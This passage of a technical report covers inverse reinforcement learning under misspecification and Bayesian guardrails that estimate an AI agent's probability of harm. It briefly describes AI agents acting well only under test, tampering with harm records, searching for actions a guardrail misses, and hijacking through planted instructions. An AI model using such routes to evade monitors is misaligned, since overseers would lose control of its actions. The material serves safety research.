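In practice, an analyst picks a model of human choice that is roughly right. Skalse and Abate study the effect of the remaining errors, assuming a finite number of states and actions and unlimited data. If the algorithm assumes that people always act optimally, its results carry no guarantee if that model is at all wrong. An algorithm that assumes noisy rationality still finds the optimal policies if people have some chance of choosing every option and choose the best one more often than any other. But there is no guarantee of this under either model if the analyst has the wrong transition probabilities or discount rate.

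That paper covers only whether the inferred reward leads to exactly the right policies. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the size of the error in the inferred reward. On its scale, the distance between two rewards is 0 if they rank all policies in the same order, about 0.5 if they are unrelated, and 1 if they rank all policies in opposite orders.

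| What is slightly wrong | Distance the error can reach | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| The observed choice probabilities | Almost 1 | Choices change smoothly with the reward, and every reward of some fixed size is possible |
| The discount rate | At least 0.5 | Adding a reward now and taking it back later, adjusted for the delay, doesn't change behaviour. Actions affect what happens next |
| The transition probabilities | At least 0.5 | Moving reward between an action's possible outcomes doesn't change behaviour if the average stays the same |

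The last two results hold however small the mistake is, if the analyst places no restrictions on the possible rewards.

A second driver shows how this can happen. The first driver has a crash weight of 56,000, so a gap with a crash risk of 1 in 10,000 carries an expected penalty of 5.6. The second has a crash weight of 1,056,000 but also gets 100 units of thrill from making it through, so the expected penalty is again 5.6 (105.6 minus 100) and the two drivers behave identically. Suppose the risk is really 1 in 20,000 and both drivers know it. The first driver's expected penalty falls to 2.8, which is still worse than waiting. The second expects a gain of about 47 and takes almost every gap. With a larger thrill, a much smaller error in the probability would have the same effect.

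An error in the discount rate causes a similar problem. Suppose a reward loses 1% of its value with each step of delay. Adding 990 units now and taking away 1,000 at the next step then leaves the total value unchanged. If the true loss is 2% per step, the same change adds 10 units, which is ten times the penalty for waiting.

These are worst cases, and one strange reward is enough to prove them. If the engineer can rule out rewards for thrills, a twofold error in the crash probability causes only a twofold error in the weight. Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the possible rewards in this way, but warn that the true reward has to be among those that remain. Ruling out thrills fails this condition for drivers who enjoy taking risks, as some do.

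The algorithm's output may not reveal that its model of how people choose is wrong. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that a wrong model still yields a well-defined reward, which may not be the person's own. People's behaviour also changes as they gain experience, but *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier attempts to model human mistakes assumed it was fixed. Under that assumption, a new driver who gradually learns to judge gaps in traffic would seem to have inconsistent preferences.

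### Learning rules from demonstrations

Some methods infer a constraint instead of a weight. The analyst knows what the demonstrators were trying to achieve and looks for shortcuts they never took. If delivery drivers always go around a schoolyard even though driving through it would be quicker, there is probably a rule against driving through it.

*ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) describes a method for learning rules in a temporal logic, which has operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". PCTL, the notation used for the drone, adds probabilities to operators like these. Two programs take turns. The first searches for a formula that is satisfied by every demonstration and broken by as many of the robot's earlier attempts as possible. It combines and alters simple formulas, keeps the best ones, and adjusts the numbers in them, such as a minimum distance. The second trains the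 robot to earn as much reward as it can without breaking the current formula. If the robot finds a shortcut that the demonstrators avoided, the first program looks for a formula that forbids it.

A formula scores zero if even one demonstration breaks it, so the method is sensitive to demonstrators' mistakes. If the driver who takes 1% of risky gaps provides 100 demonstrations, each with one such gap, there is a 63% chance that the driver takes at least one, and a rule against taking them would then score zero. Even 100 flawless demonstrations would be consistent with a driver who breaks the rule up to 3% of the time, by the rule of three.

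The numbers in a rule can also remain uncertain. If the demonstrators never accepted a gap shorter than six seconds and the robot's rejected attempts all used gaps under four, any minimum between four and six seconds fits.

A robot must also decide what to do in situations that no demonstrator encountered. It will be too cautious if it treats them all as forbidden, but may be unsafe if it treats them as allowed. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, combine the task reward and an estimate of safety into a single score for each action. Like a hazard weight, this score still trades safety against reward, so their algorithm can accept a possibly unsafe action if the reward is high enough.

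### How often learned systems break the rules

Cho and colleagues tested their method on four simulated tasks. It broke the true rules less often than the comparison methods and earned about as much reward as the demonstrators. They also transferred a learned rule to a real robot, which had to keep a peg in contact with a shallow hole while inserting it.

Other experiments show that learned behaviour can be far from reliable. *Alignment Flywheel-Guided Suppression Patching for Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests patches, which are corrections meant to suppress unwanted behaviour, in a simulated legged robot. The table gives the share of time steps on which the robot broke each of three limits.

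| Method | Speed | Tilt | Hip velocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm | 0.1% | 43.0% | 53.4% |
| MoE-GUIDE, another comparison method | 2.7% | 47.3% | 46.9% |
| "CP" patch for tilt only | 2.7% | 51.9% | 50.3% |
| "OOB Smooth" patch for tilt only | 2.4% | 16.6% | 45.2% |
| "OOB Smooth" combined patch | 1.6% | 12.8% | 27.3% |

The best patch for tilt cut violations by about 70% compared with SAC, but the robot still tilted too far on one step in eight. Another patch for tilt made the problem worse. Speeding was rare but hard to suppress without losing performance, because faster movement earned more reward. For every method except SAC, the correlation between reward and speed violations was between 0.66 and 0.81.

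*DRIVE* (2025) learns driving constraints from recordings of real traffic and gives them probabilities instead of treating them as strict rules. After 24 rounds of training, the areas it marked as forbidden closely matched the real obstacles. The four methods it compared had mean success rates of 69% to 90% across two sets of recordings, so the learned constraints would need a separate safety check before a car could rely on them.

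An experiment with a simulated toy car suggests that a few hand-written rules can make a large difference. In *Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning* (2026), the car learned from a demonstrator that sometimes braked too late for a pedestrian. The researchers added a limit on acceleration and a rule about braking for pedestrians. They gave the braking rule higher priority, and this ranking served as a hazard weight. With both rules, the car had no collisions, while the other policies in the comparison had collision rates of 14% to 31%. With only the acceleration limit, the car hit pedestrians more often than the demonstrator had, because it couldn't brake hard enough.

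### Reducing the ambiguity

An analyst can learn more by combining behaviour with other evidence, as Skalse and Abate recommend. To separate the driver's crash weight from the driver's beliefs, the analyst could ask how likely the driver thinks a crash is. However, someone who has never crashed may have no clear idea whether the risk is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000, and even experts often give badly calibrated probabilities in their own fields. The analyst could instead survey people about the weight itself, but their answers may not match how they drive.

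Active learning chooses the situations, such as the safer gap in the driver example, that would best distinguish the remaining explanations. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that a demonstrator who is slightly mistaken about the task causes only a limited error in the learned reward. The proof assumes that some reward close to the true one would explain the demonstrator's behaviour, which is hard to check for a real driver. It also excludes demonstrators who never vary their choices, because the variation reveals how strongly they prefer one option to another. In road safety, the most informative choices may be dangerous. A driving simulator avoids the danger, but drivers may take more risks when nobody can get hurt.

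The analyst can assign a probability to each candidate reward instead of choosing one. Ramachandran and Amir introduced this approach, Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, in 2007. Suppose the three crash weights in the driver example are equally likely at first, and the driver then takes 61 of 100 safer gaps. The probability that the weight is 56,000 rises to 93%, while the probability of 102,000 falls to 7% and that of 33,000 to almost zero. A cautious engineer might still use 102,000, which would add some waiting.

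But all three weights assume that the driver knows the true crash risk. If the driver underestimates it tenfold, more observations will make the analyst more confident in a number that is ten times too low. The analyst can include different beliefs among the possibilities, but more observations of this kind won't show which is right. (Proposals to keep a distribution over theories of the world face a similar limit when the true theory is missing.)

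Engineers can also restrict learned weights to choices where an error would not compromise safety. In *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic*, Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay (2025) use comparisons, rankings or demonstrations to learn how important different parts of a temporal-logic formula are, while keeping a safety guarantee. They tested the method on robot navigation and on Formula 1 data. For a car, such a formula might require both a minimum distance from cyclists and a maximum speed. The weights learned from people's preferences would then determine whether the car leaves a cyclist more room or drives more slowly than it has to, but a wrong weight wouldn't let it break either requirement. The engineer still has to choose the minimum distance, and learning the weights won't correct it if the formula requires one metre and cyclists need two.

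## AI guardrails that compute the probability of harm

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues want to assign probabilities to entire world models and update those probabilities with data, as an analyst can do with the possible values of a driver's crash weight. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a separate AI system estimate, before each action, the probability that the action will violate a safety specification. A guardrail blocks the action if the estimate exceeds a risk limit.

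Nobody can test an AI system in every situation it will meet. Bengio adds in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* that passing tests is weak evidence of safety, because attackers may try things the testers didn't, and a system that recognizes a test may behave well only during the test. A guardrail only has to check one action in one situation.

### Theories, priors and posteriors

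A theory, in this setting, is one candidate world model. It gives a probability to every possible set of observations, and to harm following from an action. The prior is the probability that the theory is true before any data arrive, and the posterior is its probability afterwards:

`posterior = prior × probability of the data under the theory / total`

The total is the sum of the same product over all theories, so the posteriors add up to 1. Harm is a yes-or-no event.

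Suppose an AI agent wants to install an update on a hospital's computers, and three theories fit the data so far.

| Theory | Posterior | Probability of harm | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The update is sound | 0.90 | 1 in a million | 0.0000009 |
| It has a minor fault | 0.09 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.00009 |
| It contains malicious code | 0.01 | 1 in 2 | 0.005 |

The average probability of harm is about 0.0051, and 98% of it comes from the least likely theory. If that theory's posterior were 0.001 instead of 0.01, and the first theory gained the difference, the average would be about 0.0006. With a risk limit of one in 500, the guardrail would block the update in the first case and allow it in the second. A tenfold error in the first theory's probability of harm would change the original average by less than 0.2%. The decision therefore depends on whether the least likely theory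 has a probability of one in 100 or one in 1,000, which is very hard to judge.

### Searching for a cautious theory

If the update is malicious, the true probability of harm is one half, about 100 times the average. Bengio and colleagues therefore look for an estimate that is at least as high as the true probability.

The first result applies to independent observations from the same distribution. The guardrail multiplies each theory's posterior by its probability of harm, picks the theory with the highest product, and uses that theory's probability of harm as its estimate. In the example it picks the malicious-code theory, so the estimate is one half. The estimate stays at one half even if that theory's posterior is cut to 0.001. If the posterior falls below 0.00018, the minor-fault theory has the higher product, and the estimate drops at once to one in 1,000.

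With enough data, the true theory has the highest posterior. From then on, another theory can have a higher product of posterior and probability of harm only if it gives a higher probability of harm, so the estimate can't be too low. But the proof doesn't establish how much data is enough.

### When the data are not independent

An agent's observations depend on its own earlier actions, so they are rarely independent, and the true theory may never become the most likely one. Bengio and colleagues instead use a weaker result, that for any δ, the true theory's posterior has a probability of at least 1 − δ of never falling below δ times its prior. If δ is 0.05, there is at least a 95% chance that the posterior never falls below a twentieth of the prior. They compare one divided by this posterior to the price of a stock that nobody can expect to profit from. The chance that such a price ever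 rises twentyfold is at most one in 20.

The guardrail can therefore keep every theory that is likely enough and use the highest probability of harm among them. It ranks the theories by posterior probability and keeps each one whose posterior is at least α, the caution setting, times the combined posterior of that theory and all the more likely ones. Changing α greatly changes the result in the hospital example.

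| α | Theories kept | Estimated probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Sound | 1 in a million |
| 0.05 | Sound, minor fault | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.005 | All three | 1 in 2 |

For the guarantee to hold, α must be smaller than δ times the prior of the true theory. That prior is unknown because nobody knows which theory is true. At 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), an α of 0.005 is small enough only if the true theory has a prior above 0.1. If a million theories start out equally likely, α has to be below one in 20 million. The guardrail may then keep so many far-fetched theories that at least one predicts harm from almost any action.

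### What the prior can and cannot get wrong

Both results require the true theory to have a prior above zero. Bengio and colleagues show what can happen otherwise with the example of a fair coin, where the only theories considered are that it lands heads 60% of the time or 40% of the time. Every head multiplies the odds on the first theory by 1.5, and every tail divides them by 1.5. After 400 tosses, there is about a one in three chance that the numbers of heads and tails differ by at least 20, which is enough to put the odds at more than 3,000 to 1 in favour of one of the two false theories. With further tosses, the posterior keeps swinging between near certainty in one theory and in the other.

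A prior that is merely too low does less damage if the theories predict different data, because the data can then correct it. For example, a signal could mean "harm has occurred" under one theory and "somebody has recorded harm" under another. As long as the records are accurate, both theories fit the data equally well, so the ratio of their posteriors stays equal to the ratio of their priors. Under the second theory, an agent could avoid "harm" by tampering with the records. A small enough α keeps both theories, so the guardrail can block the first attempt at tampering if the first theory counts tampering as harm.

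The correction is also slow when harms are rare. If one theory predicts harm one time in 1,000 and another predicts it one time in a million, a thousand safe actions cut the odds on the first relative to the second only to 37% of what they were. The malicious-code theory could be tested much faster, since four safe installations would cut its posterior from 0.01 to about 0.0006. But if the theory is true, there is a 94% chance that at least one of the four does harm, so the evidence would have to come from a safer source, such as reading the code.

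### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested several guardrails in a simulation small enough for exact calculation. An agent repeatedly chooses among ten options, each with a known set of features from a list of ten. An option's average reward is the number of its features that are also in a hidden set of features. There are 1,024 possible hidden sets, and each is a theory with the same prior probability. Actual rewards vary around the average with a standard deviation of 1.

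If a reward exceeds a threshold, the game explodes and the episode ends. The researchers set the threshold at the average reward they expected from the best option, so the most attractive choices are also the most dangerous. An episode lasts at most 25 choices, and the results are averages over 10,000 episodes.

One guardrail, included for comparison, used the true theory. It allowed almost no explosions when the risk limit was low, but many when the limit was 0.1 per choice. This happened because risk accumulates over repeated choices, even when each estimate is correct. Over 25 choices with a risk of 0.1 each, the probability of an explosion is 93%. Keeping that total below 1% would require a limit of about 0.0004 per choice.

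A guardrail that used the average over all theories also prevented explosions at low limits, although it generally earned less reward at higher ones. The cautious guardrail rejected almost everything when α was near 0 and almost nothing when α was near 1. At values in between, it did about as well as the averaging guardrail, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The first method, which wrongly assumes that the data are independent, was about as restrictive as the cautious guardrail with a very small α. In this test, the cautious bounds had no clear practical advantage over averaging.

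With 1,024 equally likely theories, the guarantee holds at 95% confidence only if α is below about one in 20,000. At larger values, the estimates were still at least as high as the true risk much more often than guaranteed, mostly because the guardrail overestimated the risk of fairly safe options. When the true risk was one half, a guardrail with a large α usually underestimated it. A developer who reported only how often the estimates were high enough would miss these underestimates.

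### From a rule in words to an event

The probability that an action breaks a rule such as "don't disclose private information" depends on what counts as private. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes keeping several interpretations of a rule and estimating the probability that an action violates at least one plausible one. Suppose an agent is about to email a list of staff names, and there is a 90% chance that the rule covers only medical and financial details, which would allow the email, and a 10% chance that it covers names too. Averaging over the two interpretations gives a 10% probability of a violation, but the probability that the email violates at least one of them is 100%. The second approach is safer, but someone has to decide which interpretations are plausible, and one far-fetched interpretation could block a lot of useful work.

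*Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) explains that the probabilities inside a language model are probabilities of sequences of words, not of states of the world. They therefore don't directly give the probability of harm either. If a model gives "yes" a 30% chance of following "Will this email harm anyone?", the figure may only reflect what people tend to write after such questions.

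*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes Scientist AI, a system meant to avoid this problem. Its training data would distinguish "someone claimed that X" from "X is true", and the guardrail would query only the second kind of statement. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues specify what converting ordinary text must achieve, but give no algorithm for doing it. They assume that the trained system would understand statements about harm as people intend them, and treat this assumption as one to be tested.

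A guardrail doesn't need a probability for a rule that a program can check exactly, such as a $100 limit on refunds. In the experiments in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026), AI agents without such checks broke rules of this kind in 20% to 78% of runs, and the checks prevented all of those violations. But *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that when danger depends on what a program computes, any algorithm for blocking dangerous programs must miss some of them or block some safe ones.

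### Who sets the limit and the caution

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues leave people to define the harmful event and decide how much added risk is acceptable. The caution setting α is just as much a policy choice, because it determines how unlikely a theory of disaster can be before the guardrail ignores it. If a regulator fixed only the risk limit, the developer in the hospital example could move the estimate from one half to one in a million by changing α. The regulator would have to fix α too, and probably the prior.

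The 2026 design also applies the limit differently, withholding an answer if giving it would raise the log-odds of harm by a set amount or more, compared with giving no answer. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of harm, so an increase of 0.7 roughly doubles a small probability. This rule counts only the risk that the answer adds. However, doubling a one-in-a-million chance of harm adds one in a million, while doubling a one-in-100 chance adds one in 100, so a fixed threshold allows more added risk when the situation is already dangerous. The rule is also based on the assumption that giving no answer is safe, which may be false in a medical emergency.

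Small increases can add up, too. If 1,000 answers each raise the log-odds of a harm by 0.01 and the increases add, its probability rises from one in a million to about 2%. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues therefore set a second limit for the whole deployment. They haven't worked out how the risks of separate answers combine, so a developer can't yet derive one limit from the other.

### Checking the estimates

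Computing exact posteriors is infeasible for any realistic set of theories, so a neural network would have to approximate them. Bengio expects the approximation to improve with more computing power, even without more data. That would bring the estimates closer to the posterior, but the posterior can itself be wrong if the prior is bad or the data are uninformative.

Checking the estimates against outcomes is slow. By the rule of three, supporting a rating of one in a million would take 3 million actions without harm.

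A quicker check is whether the estimates agree with one another. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) asked seven leading language models for the probability of an event. In separate conversations, the models also estimated the probability of each possible cause and the probability of the event given that cause. Multiplying each pair and adding the products should reproduce the direct answer. For the two most consistent models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the two figures differed by an average of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points, respectively. In every model, larger inconsistencies tended to come with larger errors, so the check can flag doubtful answers even when the correct answer is unknown.

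Consistent answers can still be wrong. GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers typically differed from its own breakdown by a factor of about 1.08 in the odds, and from the truth by a factor of about 1.4. Potash also used only events with probabilities between 10% and 90%, so the test can't show whether the error for rarer events would stay the same size in odds or in percentage points. For a harm with a probability of one in a million, an 8% error in the odds would hardly matter, but an error of 1.5 percentage points would be 15,000 times the probability itself.

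An agent may also find the estimator's mistakes. If a guardrail misses 1% of harmful actions at random, an agent that tries 100 different harmful actions has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. The 2024 paper lists such loopholes among its open problems. A miss rate measured on ordinary actions is weak evidence of the miss rate on actions an agent chooses because they pass the guardrail.

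Bengio, Richardson and colleagues also address the worry that the predictor itself might learn to hide danger in pursuit of a goal. They prove that the chance of training such a predictor is at most the product of two numbers. The first is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group of untrained ones with similar scores on the training objective, and the second is the factor by which training could raise that share. They argue that the product should be small, mainly because training never rewards the predictor for the consequences of its answers, but acknowledge that neither number can be calculated directly in practice.

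Their example is a mental-health chatbot that could do severe harm only if the guardrail made 10,000 separate mistakes. If each mistake had a 1% chance and all were independent, the chance of making them all would be 1 in 10^20,000. They stress that this is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. If a single fault caused all 10,000 mistakes, the chance of making them all would be 1%. The theorem also leaves out honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, which are a likely source of error in estimates of rare harms.

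### What researchers have built

Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero to develop Scientist AI. *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) reports that LawZero had about 40 staff in July 2026 and that its immediate goal was a guardrail that could be attached to existing models. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) proposes experiments to test the assumptions, and LawZero listed no guardrail trial among its research in late November 2026.

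The guardrails that researchers have tested are simpler. The guardrail in *OSGuard* (2026), for agents that operate a computer, labels each proposed action as allowed, unrelated or unsafe, so it produces no probability to compare with a risk limit. When it blocks an action, it gives the agent a reason, and the agent proposes another action. This can help an agent correct a mistake, but it also gives an agent with a harmful goal another attempt.

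Miss rates also vary with the type of harm. In *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 caught 85% of violations in one collection but only 54% of attacks that tried to hijack an agent with planted instructions. In both cases it wrongly blocked about one in ten harmless actions. An analyst who used the 15% miss rate from the first collection to calculate the risk of hijacking would underestimate the number of attacks that get through by a factor of about three.

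Feng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *CORA*, come closest to a guardrail with a numerical limit. Theirs is for agents that operate phone apps. A trained model scores the risk of each tap or text entry, and the guardrail stops any action with a score above a threshold. Feng and colleagues don't assume that the scores are accurate probabilities. They use actions that people have labelled as harmful or harmless to find the highest threshold for which

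`(harmful actions allowed + 1) / (labelled actions + 1) ≤ harm budget`

With a budget of 1% and 999 labelled actions, the threshold can let through at most nine harmful ones. If new actions come from the same mix as the labelled ones, on average no more than 1% of proposed actions will be both harmful and allowed. If the guardrail stops half of all actions, up to 2% of those it allows could be harmful. Feng and colleagues report that the system met its target in tests, and suggest reweighting the labelled actions when people start using a different mix of apps.

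This method works whichever theory is true and needs no prior, but it can't reach the very low limits that catastrophic harms would require. Meeting a limit of one in a million would take at least 999,999 labelled actions, even if the guardrail let none of the harmful ones through.
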